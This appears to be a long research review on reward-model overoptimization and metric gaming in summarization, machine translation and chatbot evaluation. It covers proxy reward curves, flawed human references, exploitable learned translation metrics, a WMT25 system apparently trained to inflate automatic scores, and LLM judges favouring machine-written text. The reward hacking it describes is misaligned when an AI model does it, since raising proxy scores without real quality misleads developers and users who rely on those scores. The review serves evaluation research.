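A reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, the metric it replaced. When Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward.

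### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

Drawing such a curve accurately takes very many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It chose between pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized responses against a proxy and measured the true quality with the gold model at almost no cost.

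They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by using the proxy to pick the best of n responses (best-of-n). They measured the amount of optimization by the distance d = √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0, so these curves show improvement over that model, not over people.

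Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method. Setting each formula's slope to zero gives the location of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b × distance at the peak |
| Gold score is back to 0 at | 2 × the peak distance | 2.7 × the peak distance |

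With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which requires about 1,400 responses. The gain disappears at d = 5, which requires picking from about 200 billion. Nobody will do that, so under these values best-of-n can waste effort and lose some quality but can't erase the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit because each training step can move the model further, which is how one of the summarizers reached a divergence of 250.

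Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula still predicted the gold scores. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

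Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary noise can't explain the downturn by itself. Using the same calculation as in the earlier best-of-100 example, they conclude that independent, normally distributed errors make the curve less steep but never turn it downward.

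At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) replaced the general penalty for moving away from the starting model with a penalty on outputs that the reward model's training data did not support. With this change, the proxy and gold scores rose together at distances where the ordinary penalty had failed. The paper also tested a method that holds the proxy score near a fixed threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Developers therefore can't tell when the gold score starts to fall just by watching the score they are optimizing.

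Another remedy is to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model partway through, as the summarization project did. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a final gold score of

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The extra gain, bd log k, grows more slowly with each round. The second round adds 0.69 bd, and the fourth adds only 0.29 bd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold model and found that over-optimization shrank but never disappeared, with little further improvement after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable but limited how far the model could be optimized.

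### Where the curves hold and where they don't

The main objection to these results is that a gold model stands in for human judges. Its preferences count as correct by definition, and because it shares an architecture with the proxies, it may also share errors with them that the experiment can't detect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that human choices are also an imperfect guide to what people want.

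The basic rise and fall also occurs without a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with real labelers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers are either right or wrong. As the number of candidate solutions grew, the accuracy of the highest-scoring ones first improved and then declined. Accuracy kept improving under a more cautious rule that marks down unusual candidates.

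The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape of the curve.

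Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose work Wahi summarizes, describe conditions under which optimizing for a proxy can make true quality improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, rather than rise and then fall. For several ways of selecting among finished outputs, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true score has at most one peak, and it gives a method for stopping at that peak. The method needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so someone still has to measure quality independently.

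Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the expected gain over the starting model can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is again the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons can reveal something about at most 2M of them. Every other response looks average. The most that anyone can do is choose the best of the relevant responses that appeared in the data, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm.

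The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is discouraging in practice, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The rule also implies that developers should let a model drift further only in proportion to log M. It still needs to be tested with human choices and real training, since the experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning.

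A more accurate reward model isn't always better to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of human stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the judges that answered at once produced the writer with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge was also better to train on at 79.2% accuracy than later, at 82.3%. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the weaker results.

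It's also unclear whether the higher-rated stories were better. In one of the winning set-ups, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, yet the gold model still rated them highly. A different, larger judge preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half.

Raychev and colleagues also found that loosening the constraint on drift raised the peak gold rating, with the best result at the loosest setting they tried. This is consistent with the earlier curves, since a developer who hasn't reached the peak gains by going further. But it is hard to know where the peak is.

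### Losing to the first three sentences

A positive reward in the Reddit experiment meant a score above the average human reference, which is weak evidence of quality if the references are poor. Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their models on CNN/DailyMail, where the references are news highlights. They had labelers rate several kinds of summary from 1 to 7.

| Summary of the article | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
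|---|---|---|
| First three sentences, copied | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human highlights (the reference) | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 5.25 |

An article's first three sentences, copied as a summary, scored higher than the human reference, partly because the copied text was 50% longer and covered more. The researchers estimated that it would score 5.68 at the reference's length, still slightly higher than the reference.

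The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 cases by hand. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference highlights, for reasons the researchers found sensible. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that was not in the article. For a story about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London, the reference described the robots' old car parts and camera heads but didn't mention the firm or the event.

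T5, a language model trained to imitate these highlights, also outscored them. It copied much more of its wording from the articles, which probably kept out some of the unsupported facts. A system can therefore score higher than its references without being especially good, even when it was trained on them.

Three years later, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in CNN/DailyMail and a worse one in XSUM. The references in XSUM come from the bold opening sentences of BBC articles, which the usual version of the dataset removes from the articles. Crowdworkers judged only 37% of the XSUM references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

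Poor references made both a model's summaries and an automatic metric less reliable. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five XSUM references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. Across the systems, ROUGE-L scores computed with the XSUM references had a slightly negative correlation with faithfulness. The correlation became clearly positive when the researchers recomputed the scores with better human summaries.

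### Summaries from paid writers

Zhang and colleagues got those better summaries from six freelance writers, hired through Upwork after a qualifying round. The writers summarized 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. They were paid $4 per article, and each one took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes. Crowdworkers rated 100 of these summaries, chosen at random, on the same scales as before. Faithfulness is the share of summaries judged faithful, and the other two qualities are scored from 1 to 5.

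| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Most of the model's apparent advantage over people came from the poor quality of the original references. Its summaries scored 0.95 points higher than those references on relevance, but only 0.14 points higher than the freelancers' summaries, and lower than the freelancers' on coherence.

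In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, six annotators chose between a freelancer's summary and one by the model. The researchers had adjusted the model's prompt so that both kinds averaged just over 50 words. Overall, annotators preferred the two about equally, but they hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each annotator's preferences were fairly stable, with some favouring the model and others the freelancers.

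The model copied about 12 words at a time from the article, while the freelancers copied about two. One annotator had also written summaries, paraphrasing heavily, but chose the model's 57% of the time. People evidently prefer to read summaries that differ from the ones they write, and a reward model learns only what they prefer to read.

Results for models newer than Instruct Davinci are mixed. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents of various kinds without knowing their source. They typically scored summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, higher than the five human references.

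Human summaries did better when specialists wrote them for other specialists. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) had ten experts rate one human and three AI summaries of medical research. The human summaries scored slightly higher overall, and 52% of responses ranked them first, with Anthropic's Sonnet second. But 64% of responses correctly identified the human summary, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so recognition may have influenced the ranking.

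*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human references with summaries from five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators ranked the summaries and scored them separately for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The researchers argue that a single overall preference can hide differences between these qualities, because fluent prose is hard to separate from useful content. The even split between Instruct Davinci and the freelancers could hide such differences. The researchers also collected new human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training, and these widened the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness in every dataset.

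## Machine translations that outscore human translators

Professional translators write the references for WMT, the yearly translation competition, and its annotators check those references for errors just as they check the machine translations. This makes translation a good field for distinguishing a better output from a poor reference or a faulty evaluator. Researchers have found clear cases of exploited metrics and also good evidence that some systems now translate better than the professionals WMT hires.

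### Learned metrics and expert annotators

COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors, then uses these to predict the rating a person would give. XCOMET makes a similar prediction and also marks the words it classifies as errors. MetricX, another learned metric, predicts the amount of error, so a lower score is better. COMET-QE and the newer CometKiwi score translations without a reference, which is usually called quality estimation.

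For expert ratings, WMT has relied on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which despite its name is a procedure for people. A professional translator marks each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels it major or minor. The usual formula is

MQM score = 5 × major errors + minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

A translation with one mistranslated clause and two awkward phrases scores 7, and a translation without errors scores 0. Because 0 is the best possible score, an elegant translation gets no credit over a flat but correct one.

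Error span annotation (ESA) is a simpler alternative. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

### Picking the candidate closest to the rest

A translation system can write many versions of the same sentence. In greedy decoding it writes just one, always taking the most probable next word. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a pool of candidates at random from the system's own probabilities and uses a metric to compare each candidate with the others, as if the others were references. It picks the candidate h with the highest value of

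(1 / |S|) × Σ u(x, h, h′)

where x is the source sentence, S is the pool, u is the metric and the sum runs over every h′ in the pool. The pool stands in for the correct translation, which the system doesn't have.

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) includes a German sentence about a musician called Green who left a band in 1970, three years after it was founded. Suppose the pool has three candidates, A, B and C. B and C are outputs from the paper, while A and all the scores are invented.

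- A: "Green quit the group in 1970, just three years after it formed."
- B: "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980."
- C: "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970."

| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.80 | – | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | – | 0.775 |

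(The table omits each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add about the same amount to every row.)

B wins despite being the only candidate with the wrong year, because its wording falls between that of A and C and a different year barely changes this metric's score. If the metric deducted 0.20 whenever two candidates disagreed about the year, B's average would drop to 0.625 and C would win with 0.675. The method deliberately uses the consensus effect, which can remove an error that only one candidate makes, but only if the metric gives that error enough weight.

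Quality estimation is a faster way to select a translation. The metric scores each candidate against the source, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A pool of 128 candidates needs 128 scores, compared with 16,384 for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

### Higher scores without better translations

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free metric amounts to a translation system. The metric can score any translation using only the source sentence, so anyone can translate with it by searching for the highest-scoring translation. Prism-src is literally a translation system, because its score is the probability that a translation model assigns to the text.

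Deutsch and colleagues searched for high Prism-src scores by having the metric's own model translate. For COMET-QE, they took the top candidates from a system Facebook entered in WMT 2019 and kept the one with the highest score. They also built summaries sentence by sentence to raise scores on QuestEval, a reference-free summarization metric. In every setting, the outputs they found scored higher than the human references. On German to English, the search reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, while the highest score of any 2019 entrant was 0.347.

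Some of the high-scoring machine translations were wrong. The German word "Kater" means both a tomcat and a hangover, and in one source sentence a man isn't ill but only has a bad hangover. Prism-src gave the human translation −1.6 but gave a better score, −0.4, to "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat."

Nobody rated these outputs as a whole. Deutsch and colleagues checked them with reference-based metrics, and they often scored average or worse. Metric scores are weaker evidence than human ratings.

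Amrhein and Sennrich looked for specific mistakes instead. They trained two translation systems, German to English and English to German, and drew 100 candidate translations per sentence. They used different metrics to choose among candidates drawn this way, then counted wrong numbers by hand and measured how well people's names matched those in the reference.

| Metric used to select | Wrong numbers, both directions | Matching names, English to German (out of 100) |
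|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5 |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3 |

A second human translation scored 77.7 for matching names, and ordinary decoding without a metric scored 70.0. Name matching got worse whichever metric was used to select translations, so random sampling explains some of the decline, but COMET clearly made it worse. One translation selected using COMET changed the name of Algeria's President Tebboune to "Tebboene".

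In an earlier WMT test, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with the numbers changed. This is consistent with the results here because those copies were otherwise identical. When candidates differ in many ways, a metric can penalize a wrong year too lightly. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples to fix this. Name matching rose from 54.2 to 60.5, still below the result with chrF++.

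Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether a developer can avoid the problem by selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. They drew 128 candidates per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, used each metric to select a translation, and scored the selections with all the metrics. The first row shows greedy decoding, and the figures are averages over 14 translation directions.

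| Selected by | XCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 82.3 | 76.8 | 1.58 | 57.2 |
| XCOMET | 89.9 | 80.8 | 1.25 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi | 86.6 | 85.5 | 1.43 | 51.7 |
| MetricX | 85.5 | 79.0 | 0.66 | 50.3 |

Scores on each learned metric rose most when that metric was used to select the translations, but scores on the other learned metrics rose too. A developer who selected with MetricX and evaluated with XCOMET would have reported a gain of 3.2 points. Professional raters annotated translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and their MQM scores showed no improvement over greedy decoding when a single metric was used for selection. As with the second caption retriever that Luo and colleagues tried, a held-out evaluator was little help because it shared the errors of the one used for selection.

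Selection worked better with several metrics at once. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. The best combination included both learned and word-overlap metrics, and raters scored the translations it selected significantly better than greedy translations. Presumably a bad translation is less likely to benefit from the errors of many dissimilar metrics at once. Selecting by a single metric may also work in some settings, since raters in some earlier studies preferred translations chosen that way. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that single-metric selection tends to favor fluent but inaccurate candidates.

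### Experts rank the human reference lower

The systems in those experiments are now old, and experts sometimes rate the best current ones above professional translators. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) revisits WMT's MQM annotations from 2022 to 2024, which evaluated the human reference alongside the machine translations. Where two ranks appear below, WMT had annotated two human translations.

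| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
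| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, where the reference seems to have been poor. Kovacs and colleagues found errors in it and used a replacement in their own work.

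Poor references explain the 2024 results less convincingly, because the Spanish reference had the smallest share of segments with errors in the table and still came eighth. The error shares are only a rough guide, though, because they depend on how closely annotators look. The 86.2% for English to Chinese comes from a release with three annotations per segment, which gave more chances to find an error.

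Human references did rather better in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a human reference. The organizers used a model that predicts translation difficulty to find harder texts. The reference was in the top group in six of the 15 pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in ten.

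The gap varied widely in size and direction. From English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 out of 100 and Gemini scored 77.6. From English to Russian, the human translation scored 70.5, behind nine systems including Gemini at 83.4. Annotators used MQM for only two pairs, and the human reference was first in one (Japanese to Chinese) and tied for first in the other (English to Korean). REBEAL's subtitle says that human references are "no longer the best translation", which was true of the 2024 pairs but is too sweeping for those of 2025.

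### Raters, guidelines and translators

The rankings might have shifted because WMT changed its raters, its instructions or its translators. Kim and colleagues compare ranks only within a single year for this reason. Within one campaign, a strict rater should lower every score, not just the human translator's. But raters disagree about which errors matter, which can change the ranking.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show how much a human translation's rank can change when translations are rated again. They had other professional translators rate some of WMT25's English-to-Japanese translations, with more detailed instructions on what each range of scores means. In the official results, the human translation came first, with 89.2 to Gemini's 85.8. In the new ratings of ten translations, it came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time, tied for fourth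 when they saw two, and third when they saw three or four. Gemini and Algharb, a system with 14 billion parameters, scored higher than the human translation every time.

The new study used fewer passages and no fiction, so the raters and instructions may not fully explain the difference. But the official Japanese result was already doubtful, because when the organizers had all 40 raters score the same set of translations, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.28.

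MQM has a similar problem. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that agreement between experts on WMT's 2023 data was well below the level statisticians usually require for even tentative conclusions. When one annotator found no errors in a passage, another usually found some. A difference of two or three places between a human and a machine therefore doesn't mean much.

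The choice of translator also matters. The two German references were two places apart in 2022 and three in 2024, but this difference can explain only part of the result, since even the better 2024 reference ranked only sixth. In 2025, different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies, which may partly explain why the human translation did so well in Icelandic and so badly in Russian. Kocmi and colleagues also note that these translations don't necessarily get the checking and editing that a sworn or published translation would, so a system that beats them hasn't necessarily beaten the best human translators.

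Human translators could be at a disadvantage under the guidelines if they take more risks with their wording. A researcher with translation experience examined this for English to Serbian by re-annotating 40 documents in nine versions, marking errors and passages that departed from the English but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's and around 1% or less in those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Gemini still had a better score and fewer errors than the human translation. Counting the natural passages as a bonus did not reverse their order.

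This independent check used only one annotator and 40 documents, but it agrees with the official Serbian ranking. Raters, guidelines and translators can each move a human reference by several places, but they don't easily explain why human references fell from first to sixth and ninth in English to German, or trailed by 13 points in Russian. Better systems are probably the main reason for the shift.

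### What a flawed reference does to a metric

Kim and colleagues also damaged some references on purpose to test how metrics respond to flawed ones. They took 705 passages for each of three language pairs (English to German, Chinese and Korean) and scored each passage's machine translation twice, once against a clean reference and once against a damaged one. The table gives the share of passages in which the translation scored higher against the damaged reference.

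| Damage to the reference | Example | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "have" becomes "ahve" | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated words | "a car" becomes "ein Auto" | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language | Spanish in place of English | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong sentence | A neighboring sentence replaces the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Added sentence | A neighboring sentence follows the right one | 0% | 3% | 0% |
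| Reversed meaning | "improved" becomes "did not improve" | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Swapped name | "Vicente Siso" becomes "Pablo Picasso" | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Native speakers who compared clean and damaged references in a sample preferred the clean one in 99.8% of comparisons and called the rest ties.

XCOMET and MetricX were worst at detecting swapped names, and they missed the damage more often when fewer names were swapped. In the passages with the fewest swaps, the damaged reference raised XCOMET's score 38% of the time, compared with 9% in those with the most. Real name errors tend to be the kind that is harder to detect, since 87% of the reference passages with a name error had exactly one. When Kim and colleagues used the damaged references to rank nine translation systems, XCOMET and MetricX reversed the order of one to three of the 36 pairs, and chrF reversed six to eight.

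The average chrF score rose by 43 points on a scale of 100, which a changed name can't plausibly cause by itself. The metric counts matching characters, so putting "Pablo Picasso" in the reference should slightly lower the score of a translation that correctly says "Vicente Siso". GPT-5.5 made the swaps, and it or some later step may have changed other wording too, which would also affect the XCOMET and MetricX figures.

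Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects swapped names is too strong for XCOMET and MetricX, which on average gave lower scores with the damaged references, as they should. But the finding fits what Amrhein and Sennrich saw in COMET four years earlier.

Naturally occurring errors seem to do less harm to learned metrics. The 2024 German data has two human translations of each passage, so the researchers took passages where one translation had no marked errors and scored it using the other as the reference. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 when the reference was also clean and 0.910 when it was flawed. The average for CometKiwi, which does not use a reference, fell further, from 0.963 to 0.895. Most of XCOMET's drop may therefore have come from harder passages rather than from the flawed references.

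### Egyptian Arabic at WMT25

WMT25 was a natural experiment in which a developer trained a system on learned metrics and people then rated its translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) published automatic scores for every entrant before the human ratings were in. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, had the best combined automatic score from English to Egyptian Arabic. The last column shows the official human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The MetricX scores have their sign reversed, so closer to 0 is better.

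| Translation | XCOMET | MetricX | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | – | – | – | – | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.238 | −8.5 | 0.533 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.267 | −7.6 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.388 | −5.7 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 3.2 |

All three learned metrics scored the 7B model well above Gemini. The raters ranked the human reference first, Gemini fourth, and the 7B model in a group tied for roughly 11th to 16th out of 19.

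The GPT-4.1 judge came closer, but it put the 7B model only 9.5 points behind Gemini, while the human raters put it 57 points behind. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own translations, and LLM judges can favor their own output. The organizers used Command A as a second judge. Averaged over the two judges, Gemini got 82.0, the 7B model about 75.7 and the human reference 73.0, even though people had rated the 7B model's translation almost worthless and the human reference the best.

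The reason was that many of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic. The instructions told raters to give a translation in the wrong variety a zero, and the raters consistently did. Almaghout and colleagues gave four newer language models the same instruction, but the models still gave high scores to accurate translations into Standard Arabic. The learned metrics were even less likely to catch the problem, because quality estimation generally has no input for specifying the intended language.

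The 7B model therefore most likely wrote decent Standard Arabic rather than gibberish, despite its score of 3.2. Other systems made the same mistake, including Algharb, which also scored 3.2 with the raters but got the highest score of any system from the Command A judge. The metrics' failure to detect the wrong variety explains how the 7B model could score well, but not why it beat all the other systems that made the same mistake.

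Its training is a likely reason. According to Kocmi and colleagues, its developers used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from an LLM judge, DeepSeek V3, which was given the same kind of grading prompt that the organizers used. The combined automatic score relied on a smaller XCOMET and two other judges, so the model had been trained to raise similar scores. The organizers had combined several metrics to make such optimization harder, but they warned that learned metrics tend to agree with one another and that entrants might also have trained on LLM judges.

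The other languages are a better test of that explanation, since most of them had no confusion over varieties. The 7B model had the highest automatic score in every pair that people rated except English to Bhojpuri. The raters never ranked it first outright, though it tied for first in Italian and Korean. In Japanese it shared roughly eighth to 12th place, and in Icelandic it came fifth, 24 points behind the human translation. Several other systems that had used metrics in training or selection also dropped when people rated them.

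These inflated scores also influenced which systems the human raters saw. The organizers couldn't have every entrant rated, so they used the automatic score to choose about 18 per language pair. A system that wrote good Egyptian Arabic but scored poorly on the metrics might never have reached the raters.

The 7B model was still a good translator for its size. It was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs. Of the 15 pairs with a human reference, raters scored its translations above the professional's in seven, including Chinese, Russian and Czech.

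## Chatbot answers preferred to human answers by reward models and LLM judges

Most requests to a chatbot, such as one for a poem or for advice about a difficult landlord, have no single right answer, so developers usually compare two answers and count how often their system's answer wins. Chatbot answers regularly beat human ones in these comparisons. But the judge is often another language model, and language models tend to choose machine-written text more often than people do.

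### Computing a win rate

AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot benchmark, has 805 instructions. For each one, the chatbot and a fixed baseline both write an answer, and a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability p that the chatbot's answer is better. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the win rate is the average of these probabilities:

win rate = 100% × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

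A reward model can produce the same kind of probability if its developers apply the function σ to the difference between the two answers' scores, as in the summarization experiments.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the LLM judge's prompt for MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark. The prompt instructs the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the answers, but judges don't reliably ignore either.

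AlpacaEval's baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, so a win rate of 60% means that the judge prefers the chatbot to GPT-4 Turbo. It has no bearing on whether the chatbot writes better than people. For that, the baseline has to be human writing, and then a bias toward machine text no longer cancels out. If the judge gives any machine-written text a bonus b, then

P(judge prefers the machine's answer to the person's) = σ(Q(machine) − Q(human) + b)

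If the two answers are equally good and b is 1, the machine wins 73% of the time.

After a correction for answer length, AlpacaEval's ranking has a correlation of 0.98 with that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots. This is good evidence that AlpacaEval's LLM judge ranks chatbots much as people do. But the correlation would be the same whether or not the judge was biased toward chatbot answers over human ones, because neither benchmark includes human-written answers.

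### Comparisons with human writing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it built a chatbot, reports that hired annotators wrote 27,540 example answers for the chatbot to imitate. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find the chatbot's answers "often competitive" with the annotators'. They decided to put more of their annotation effort into having annotators choose between answers.

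The paper also suggests how a chatbot could come to write better answers than the human annotators it learns from. Annotators' answers vary in quality, so a chatbot trained to imitate them also learns from the careless ones. When annotators choose between answers instead, they can reject careless ones and recognize good ones that they couldn't have written themselves. This is plausible, but an informal check of 180 examples by the chatbot's own developers is weak evidence that the chatbot had already surpassed the annotators.

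Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tested a GPT-4 judge on the freelancers' news summaries that Zhang and colleagues had collected. The judge rates a summary from 1 to 5. Language models tend to repeat the same whole number, so the researchers sampled each rating 20 times and used

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

where p(k) is the share of ratings equal to k. On a standard set of machine summaries, this judge agreed with people better than any earlier metric, with an average rank correlation of 0.514.

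The researchers sorted pairs of freelance and GPT-3.5 summaries into three groups, according to whether people had preferred the freelancer's, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated them equal. The judge gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, but the gaps were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. The judge's scores also partly matched people's preferences, because the freelancers' summaries scored higher in the group where people had preferred them than in the other two.

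Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The human annotators had barely agreed with one another, so their preferences may be a poor standard, or GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 uses to write them. The second explanation fits better, because noisy annotators could explain why GPT-4 didn't follow their choices, but not why it favored GPT-3.5's summaries in every group when the annotators as a whole had no clear preference.

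Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran a larger test with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human-written sales listing, abstract or plot summary. Five language models wrote their own versions, and the same five then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Research assistants made the same comparisons without knowing which versions were machine-written. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine's text.

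| Machine text | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to cite or which film to buy. Both texts in a pair described the same item, so ideally the wording shouldn't have mattered much. Laurito and colleagues accept that good prose might carry some real information about an item, but they treat the human rate as an upper limit on how much, so any higher rate suggests a bias.

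The argument is strongest for products, where people preferred the human text but the models overwhelmingly chose the machine's. It is weaker for abstracts, because people liked GPT-4's versions too, and a clear abstract may well be a sign of a clear paper. There were also only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

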